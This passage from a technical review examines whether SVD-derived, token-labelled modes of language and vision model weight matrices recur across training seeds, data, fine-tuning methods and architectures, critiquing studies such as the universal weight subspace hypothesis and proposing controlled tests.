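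The recurrence rate also depends on the method. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match in a second run fell from 91.8 per cent with 512 features to 54.5 per cent with 32,768. Gerasimov and colleagues found that an older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features but rebuilt the activations less accurately. Training the main type for longer reduced the unstable share, but only to about 8 per cent.

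As a control, they trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features were stable, although automatic descriptions of them could still score highly. Checking whether features recurred therefore revealed a problem that the description scores would have missed.

But these experiments vary the autoencoder's seed and keep the language model fixed. SVD of the same model would return the same modes every time, apart from sign flips and ties between singular values. The recurrence rates therefore can't predict how many modes would reappear if the language model were retrained.

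### A direct test for labelled modes

No known published study tests whether token-labelled weight modes recur across seeds. Dar and colleagues' comparison of two BERT models comes closest, but it averaged over whole layers. The models for a better test already exist. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released enough new models to bring the total to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The paper also mentions an earlier set of ten GPT-2 runs at 124 million and 355 million parameters, the sizes of GPT-2 Small and Medium. An analyst could use the Medium-sized runs to check whether a retrained GPT-2 Medium again has a head with separate modes for cold, rain, the undead and dogs.

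Some disagreement between the networks' modes would be real, because they don't behave identically. Van der Wal and colleagues compared how models with different seeds answered two sets of science questions. At the end of training, Cohen's kappa was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Two of the ten largest models also had sudden jumps in their loss and performed unusually, so anyone testing these models should report those two separately. Each seed changed both the initial weights and the make-up of the training batches, so we can't tell from these models which of the two caused a difference.

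The analyst would have to search all heads for corresponding modes. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looked for heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds at four of the PolyPythias sizes. These heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps in every run, but their positions in the network varied more than their timing. Trott suggests that corresponding heads might occupy similar regions of weight space, but did not test this.

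The first step would be to align the two residual streams. Let e_t and e′_t be the vectors for token t in the two output matrices, with the normalisation factors included. The best rotation comes from another SVD:

Σₜ e′ₜeₜᵀ = ASBᵀ, Q = ABᵀ

Fitting Q to half of the vocabulary and checking it on the other half would show how well any rotation can align the streams. The analyst could then give each pair of OV modes the score

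|u′·Qu| × |v′·Qv|

and keep the best match for each mode. The PolyPythias model with 160 million parameters has 9,216 OV modes in a 768-dimensional stream. If all the directions were random, the best score for a mode would be only about 0.01. Real modes share directions such as token frequency, so unmatched modes from heads at a similar depth would be a stricter baseline.

Two comparisons would help to interpret the scores. Comparing late checkpoints from a single run would give a reasonable upper limit for agreement. The second comparison would randomly rotate the modes within each head's subspace. If the rotated modes matched equally well, the subspace would be reproducible but the individual modes would not.

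Similar labels on matched modes would add little further evidence, because if Q maps one model's writing direction and token vectors closely onto the other's, the top tokens must be nearly the same. Independent evidence would have to come from running the models. The analyst could give both networks the same text and correlate the activity of each matched pair, then remove each mode from its network and compare which predictions change.

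## How much do data and architecture change the explanations?

Changing the training data or the architecture could change what a network's modes are about, as well as how a subject is divided among them. The evidence is hard to interpret because released models usually differ in data, tokenizer, architecture and length of training at once. Only a few experiments have changed one of these while keeping the others fixed.

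### A subspace shared by a thousand models

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that data matter little. They analysed more than 1,100 trained networks and concluded that networks with the same architecture converge to a shared low-dimensional subspace of weights, largely regardless of their data and initial weights. The collection included about 500 vision transformers, 50 LLaMA-3-8B models, 177 GPT-2 models, 8 Flan-T5 models and 500 low-rank adapters (LoRAs) for the language model Mistral-7B. A LoRA adapts a weight matrix to a new task by adding a product BA of two thin matrices and training only B and A.

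For each layer, the method stacks the corresponding weights of all the models, subtracts the mean, and applies SVD. It keeps enough of the leading directions to account for a chosen share of the variance, then approximates each model's weights as the mean plus a combination of those directions. The directions summarise a population of models, so they aren't the modes of any single weight matrix.

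In most collections, a few directions, often 16 or fewer, held most of the variance. The researchers then used only 16 directions per layer to rebuild five vision transformers that they had left out of the stack. The average accuracy of these models fell from 91.3 to 87.8 per cent, compared with a fall from 94.4 to 94.1 per cent for models in the stack.

Shared ancestry could explain much of this. Kaushik and colleagues describe the LLaMA and Flan-T5 models as fine-tuned, so each set started from the same pretrained weights. In a figure caption, they call the vision transformers "randomly initialized", but many of the models' names begin with "vit-base-patch16-224", the name of a pretrained Google model. Others, such as "vit-dropout-0.2" and "vit-dropout-0.3", look like repeated runs with one setting changed. The GPT-2 list includes OpenAI's original model and several apparent copies of it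 in other file formats. More than half of the listed GPT-2 models come from one user and are named after software projects.

To see why this matters, write the weights of fine-tuned model i as

Wᵢ = W₀ + Dᵢ

where W₀ is the common starting point and Dᵢ is the change from fine-tuning. Suppose that W₀ has a squared length of 100, that each Dᵢ has a squared length of 1, and that the changes have nothing in common. If W₀ stays in the stack, a single direction accounts for about 99 per cent of the total. If the analyst subtracts the average model instead, W₀ disappears from the stack, but the approximation adds it back. In both cases the rebuilt models resemble the originals, even though fine-tuning moved each one in a different direction. Rebuilding every model from the average alone, with its own final layer, would show how much the shared directions contribute.

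*Revisiting the Role of Pretrained Weights in Model Merging* reports that, in fine-tuned models, the part of the pretrained weights along their dominant singular vectors is essential for performing well across tasks.

The Mistral adapters are the best test of whether models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks move in the same few directions, because they contain only the weight changes from fine-tuning. Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt adapters for nine unseen tasks from directions found in varying numbers of other adapters, and scored the resulting models' answers by their overlap with reference answers.

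| Adapters used to find the directions | Score on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| 50 | 55.8 |
| 150 | 66.1 |
| 250 | 71.9 |
| 450 | 72.3 |
| Original adapters, not rebuilt | 73.7 |

The shared directions transfer to new tasks, though it took about 250 adapters to find enough of them. Some of the similarity between adapters may come from their initial weights. LoRA training normally starts A at random values and B at zero. If all 500 runs used the same seed, the A matrices of these rank-16 adapters started with the same 16 rows and may have kept much of them. Kaushik and colleagues also acknowledge that B and A are not unique, since BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A) for any invertible matrix R. Their result therefore concerns the stored factors, and they suggest repeating the analysis on the product BA.

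### Networks with no common ancestor

A later version of the paper adds a test whose results can't be explained by shared ancestry, because it uses nine ResNet-50 image classifiers that were each trained from scratch. They were trained on different datasets, including photographs of places, medical scans, faces and house numbers. Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt each of five classifiers using directions they found in the other eight.

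| Variance kept (%) | Accuracy of rebuilt classifiers (%) |
|---|---|
| 60 | 56.7 |
| 70 | 70.0 |
| 80 | 77.9 |
| 90 | 80.4 |
| 95 | 80.9 |
| Original classifiers | 81.0 |

The result is less general than it looks because of how the researchers stacked the weights. A convolutional filter has a small grid of weights, called a kernel, for each input channel. The researchers made each kernel a separate row, so a 3 × 3 kernel became a row of nine numbers, which nine directions can always rebuild exactly. In the standard ResNet-50 design, 36 of the 52 convolutional layers they compared have 1 × 1 kernels. Each row for those layers is a single number, which one direction can rebuild exactly whatever the network has learned.

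Networks trained on faces and on house numbers use similar small spatial patterns in their 3 × 3 kernels. The published number of coefficients needed to explain 80 per cent of the variance works out to fewer than two directions per kernel on average, whereas two of the nine directions would explain only about 22 per cent of the variance in random kernels. A fixed set of smooth patterns not taken from any network might explain nearly as much of the variance, and would be a useful control.

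The ResNet test ignores how a layer combines channels, though most of what a deep layer computes depends on this. The modes that Praggastis and colleagues found in VGG-16, such as the one that responds to fur, are combinations of many channels, so the test doesn't show whether modes like these recur when the data change.

Kaushik and colleagues also trained 20 small networks from scratch, each to generate one three-dimensional shape, and compared their ordinary weight matrices. The published samples came from directions found in all 20 networks, including the one being rebuilt, which makes the task easier. The average distance between the generated points and the true shape still rose from 0.051 to 0.087.

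The later version also contains a theorem about when two networks should agree. It assumes that training makes each layer's leading weight directions match the directions along which the layer's inputs vary most. Two networks trained on enough data from the same source will then have nearly the same leading directions in the first layer, because their inputs are the same. For deeper layers, the theorem also assumes that similar directions in one layer lead to similar inputs for the next. That assumption fails if the networks order their neurons differently. Kaushik and colleagues call the first assumption an open problem for nonlinear networks. The theorem also covers only networks trained on the same kind of data, so it can't explain agreement between networks trained on different kinds.

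On their project page, Kaushik and colleagues suggest that architecture determines the geometry of the weights more than data do. Their experiments could not establish this because the team compared models only within each architecture. They state that no current method can compare subspaces across architectures, and they leave controlled tests of individual factors to future work.

### What fine-tuning can do to a mode

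Fine-tuning adds a change ΔW to a matrix W, and ΔW can affect W's modes in three ways. If ΔW equals δuₖvₖᵀ, where uₖ and vₖ are the directions of an existing mode, then only that mode's singular value changes, from σₖ to σₖ + δ. If ΔW connects the reading direction of one mode to the writing direction of another, those two modes' directions rotate. A large ΔW along directions unlike those of any existing mode can create a new mode.

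When fine-tuning makes a low-rank change, it can create a top mode that no earlier label describes. Suppose that no singular value of W exceeds 1 and that fine-tuning adds 10pqᵀ, where p and q are unit vectors. By Wedin's bound, the two directions of the new top mode lie within about 7 degrees of p and q. In 1,024 dimensions, a random p would be nearly perpendicular to every writing direction that the earlier labels describe.

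In 2024, Shuttleworth and colleagues found such modes, which they called "intruder dimensions", in models fine-tuned with LoRA but not in models fine-tuned by updating all the weights. This is consistent with an observation, cited by Kaushik and colleagues, that LoRA updates align only weakly with the pretrained weights. Anyone reusing labels should therefore check how a model was fine-tuned as well as what data it was fine-tuned on.

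Gentile and colleagues used SITH, their method for labelling CLIP's modes, to study ordinary fine-tuning. They conclude in their abstract that fine-tuning mainly reweights a stable set of meaningful directions and learns few entirely new features, but in their introduction they write that the directions turn subtly towards the subject of the new task. Reweighting would change only the singular values and leave every label intact, whereas turning the directions could eventually change the labels.

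The two descriptions are compatible if the turns are small. A direction that turns by 30 degrees still has a cosine of 0.87 with its original direction, so many of the same phrases may remain closest to it. CLIP-SVD learns new tasks by training only CLIP's singular values, so reweighting the existing directions can be enough, though ordinary fine-tuning may work differently.

### Changing only the data

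In a more controlled test, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (*Diffract*, 2026) continued training copies of the same pretrained language model on different kinds of text, including mathematics, instructions, computer code and general web text. The models came from the open OLMo 2 family and had 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Most of the additional training runs used 20 billion tokens. Copies of the same model shared their architecture, tokenizer and starting weights, so differences between them came mainly from the new data.

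The singular values hardly changed. To confirm that the small changes were unimportant, the researchers replaced the singular values of each adapted matrix with the original ones:

W″ = U′ΣV′ᵀ

Here U′ and V′ hold the new writing and reading directions, and Σ holds the old singular values. The model performed as well as before the replacement, so what it had learned from the new data was in the directions. This is nearly the opposite of reweighting, where the singular values change and the directions stay the same. The reverse experiment on CLIP, with new singular values and old directions, would directly test Gentile and colleagues' conclusion.

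Borodin and colleagues measured how far a direction had turned by comparing it with every direction in the original matrix and keeping the best match. Unlike Yunis's score, this measure isn't affected when two modes swap ranks. The directions that changed most had singular values in narrow peaks of the spectrum, where many values lie close together. Modes with singular values this close mix easily, so some of the apparent learning could be mixing within stable subspaces. The principal angles between groups of modes would show how much.

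The kind of data affected which heads changed. In the model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, some heads changed substantially regardless of the new data, while others changed mainly with mathematics or mainly with general text. General text, which resembled the original training data, rotated the directions least. In a model pretrained on 20 billion tokens, the changes were spread more evenly across heads. A label from the original model is therefore more reliable for some heads than for others, and when the new data resemble the old.

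How far a head's directions turn is a poor guide to whether the head matters for the new task. The researchers restored heads to their original state a few at a time and measured how well the model solved mathematical problems. Choosing heads by how far their directions had turned worked about as well as choosing at random. When they instead chose heads by comparing each head's change on the new data with its change on general text, they could restore up to 60 per cent of the heads without a significant loss. Restoring about 15 per cent of the heads in the 7-billion-parameter model raised its score by up to 4 per cent. Many of the changes that would affect a mode's label may therefore contribute little to the new ability.

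The training objective can affect how the weights change as much as the data does. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with six different objectives. Three of them, all variants of imitating worked solutions, changed the weights in almost the same direction, with cosines of at least 0.97. A fourth, DPO, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, changed the weights in a subspace perpendicular to the others. The DPO model also scored highest on a set of school mathematics problems, with 93.5 per cent compared with 87 to 88 per cent.

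### What three output matrices contain

Labels for the output matrix might reveal the original training data more directly, because every predicted token depends on that matrix. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* decomposes it in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. The method takes five lines of code and doesn't require running the models.

Labelling is simpler here than for other matrices. Each mode reads a direction v in the final residual stream and writes a direction u with one coordinate per token, so the largest coordinates of u identify the tokens the mode promotes most. Since Wv = σu, this gives the same ranking as the vocabulary projection of v. The method also doesn't need to assume that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end. The study lists the top 20 tokens for each of the first 30 modes.

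| | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 201,088 | 256,000 | 151,936 |
| Dimensions of the stream | 2,880 | 2,304 | 1,536 |
| Two largest singular values | 21.8 and 11.4 | 409.7 and 107.2 | 135.4 and 22.9 |
| Most coherent token groups | Punctuation and common words | English in pre-1800s spelling | Korean characters |
| Other groups | Software terms, Chinese characters, numbers | French adjectives, adverbs such as "obviously" | Mixtures of languages and subjects |

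The old spellings in Gemma use the long s, which looks like an f, so "House" appears as "Houfe". The study concludes that Google trained Gemma on many digitised historical documents. It attributes Qwen's mixed groups to broad, lightly curated data. Several of Qwen's modes contain words that the study omits as too offensive to print.

Groups like these do depend on data in some way, but the comparison can't show how. A token can appear in a list only if it is in the tokenizer's vocabulary, and developers may build a tokenizer from different text than they use to train the model. The study finds evidence of such mismatches. It scores each token by its coordinates in all the modes, weighted by the singular values, and treats a very low score as a sign that the token hardly appeared in the model's training data. In GPT-OSS-120B, the low-scoring tokens included many Chinese phrases from gambling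 advertisements, which were presumably common in the text used to build the tokenizer but rare in the training data.

Gemma's old spellings could instead look coherent because the model rarely saw them in training. The study notes that tokens absent from training tend to end up with nearly identical vectors, so a group of rare tokens could look very coherent. In most GPT-2 heads, the first mode sorts tokens from common to rare. The first mode's list in Gemma's output matrix also contains old spellings, which could be the rare end of a similar ordering. The lists show only one end of each mode, so printing the other end would be an easy way to check.

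The singular values are also hard to compare. The study applies SVD to the raw matrices without folding in the factors of the final normalisation, which differ between models. Gemma also uses the same matrix for embedding and output, so that matrix has to represent input tokens as well as predict the next one. The three models differ in vocabulary, architecture, size and data, so comparing them can't show which difference produced which pattern.

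The study also compares base models with versions trained further to follow instructions, which is closer to a controlled test. Gemma's token groups were unchanged. In Qwen, the tokens listed for the second mode changed from brackets to words from several languages, which the study interprets as a reassignment of the mode. But the two lists could be opposite ends of the same mode, since its sign is arbitrary and may have flipped between versions. Modes could also easily have mixed or swapped places, because Qwen's second to twentieth singular values are only about 0.5 apart on average. Matching modes by similarity and printing both ends would test these explanations.

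Borodin and colleagues' models could help isolate the effect of data. They include copies of one model, with the same tokenizer, that were trained further on either mathematics or general text. If only the mathematics version's output matrix gained a coherent group of mathematical terms, the mathematical data would probably be the cause.

### Matrix type, shape and size

Even within one model, different kinds of matrix have different spectra. In OLMo 2, Borodin and colleagues found that the spectra of MLP matrices were fairly smooth, with a long tail of large values. The attention heads' spectra looked similar after 20 billion tokens of pretraining, but from 100 billion tokens onwards they developed isolated large values and several narrow peaks. All these matrices were trained on the same data, so the difference must come from their role, their shape or how training updates them.

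Part of the difference exists before training, because the Marchenko-Pastur range depends on a matrix's shape. For matrices with the dimensions of those in GPT-2 Medium and entries of typical size s, the ranges are:

| Matrix | Shape | Range when random | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query matrix of one head | 64 × 1,024 | 24s to 40s | 0.25s |
| Query matrix of all 16 heads together | 1,024 × 1,024 | About 0 to 64s | 0.06s |
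| First MLP matrix | 4,096 × 1,024 | 32s to 96s | 0.06s |

Splitting the query matrix by head removes the very small singular values and makes the average gap four times as wide. Borodin and colleagues split their attention matrices by head, whereas Staats and colleagues decomposed theirs whole, so their attention spectra are not directly comparable.

Model size seems to matter less than matrix type. The complex attention spectra appeared in OLMo models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Comparing models within one family is fairer than comparing GPT-2 with Llama, but the larger OLMo models were also trained on somewhat more text. The best evidence on how size affects labels is still Millidge and Black's finding that three sizes of GPT-2 had about the same share of interpretable modes. Borodin and colleagues studied the spectra and directions but did not label the modes, so their results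 don't show whether larger OLMo models are easier to interpret.

### When the architecture changes the matrix

Some architectural changes alter the kind of object an analyst decomposes. In GPT-2, each attention head has its own value matrix W_V and output matrix W_O. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads (four in Llama-3.1-8B) share one key matrix and one value matrix. Each head still has its own OV matrix, but all the heads in a group read from the same subspace of the residual stream.

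The heads can still divide this subspace differently. Suppose two heads share a value matrix that leaves its two-dimensional input unchanged. One head's output matrix has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and the other's has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Both OV matrices have singular values 3 and 1, but the first head's modes read along the axes and the second's read along the diagonals. If an analyst stacked the two OV matrices and decomposed them together, the top mode would read at 22.5 degrees, halfway between the two heads' top reading directions.

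Separate decompositions describe the individual heads, while the stacked one describes what the group as a whole reads most strongly. Finding modes that read place names in all four heads of a group is weaker evidence than finding them in four GPT-2 heads, because the group's shared value matrix limits what all four can read. Similarly, the heads' QK matrices share the subspace they read from the earlier token.

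Gated MLPs are also hard to compare with ungated ones. Llama's W_gate and W_up both read from the residual stream, and neither corresponds exactly to the single matrix that does so in GPT-2's MLPs. Staats and colleagues found unusually small singular values in both kinds of MLP matrix in BERT and Pythia, but not in Llama's W_down, which writes to the stream. The gate might explain this difference, but Llama also differs from those models in size, data and training.

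To test the effect of gating, researchers would need to train two models on the same text with the same tokenizer and seed, one with gated MLPs and one without. They would still have to decide whether to compare the ungated model's first MLP matrix with W_gate, W_up, or both stacked together.

### Why some networks give their modes words

Architecture has its clearest effect on whether an analyst can label modes with words at all. In CLIP's image encoder, as in a language model, every layer adds its output to the residual stream. Gentile and colleagues write the final state of the token that represents the whole image as

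x_final = x₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + …

where x₀ is the starting vector and a and m are the contributions of the attention layers and MLPs. Apart from the final normalisation, CLIP then multiplies this sum by one projection matrix P, so

P x_final = Px₀ + Pa₁ + Pm₁ + Pa₂ + Pm₂ + …

A mode in any attention layer writes a direction that has the right number of coordinates for P and a direct path to it. SITH can therefore match the direction with phrases.

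A plain convolutional network such as VGG-16 has no such path. With three layers, its output would be

y = W₃ g(W₂ g(W₁x))

A mode of W₁ writes into a space that only W₂ reads, after the nonlinear function g is applied. W₃ may read from a space with a different number of dimensions, in which case the mode's writing direction can't be multiplied by W₃. Only the last matrix writes directly to the network's outputs, which in a classifier correspond to named classes. For every other layer, the analyst has to look at the images that activate a mode, as Praggastis and colleagues did.

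ResNet-50 falls between the two. Its blocks add their outputs to a running set of channels, but the network applies a ReLU after each addition and changes the number of channels several times. A writing direction in the last few blocks has the right size for the final classification matrix, so an analyst could rank the classes by how much it raises their scores. The ranking would be approximate because of the ReLUs, and it wouldn't work for earlier blocks, which have a different number of channels.

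CLIP's modes can have labels such as "scarlet reds" because its developers trained it on images with captions. A vision transformer trained only to classify photographs has the same kind of residual stream as CLIP's image encoder, but its final matrix maps that stream to a fixed list of classes, so a residual stream alone isn't enough to label modes with words.
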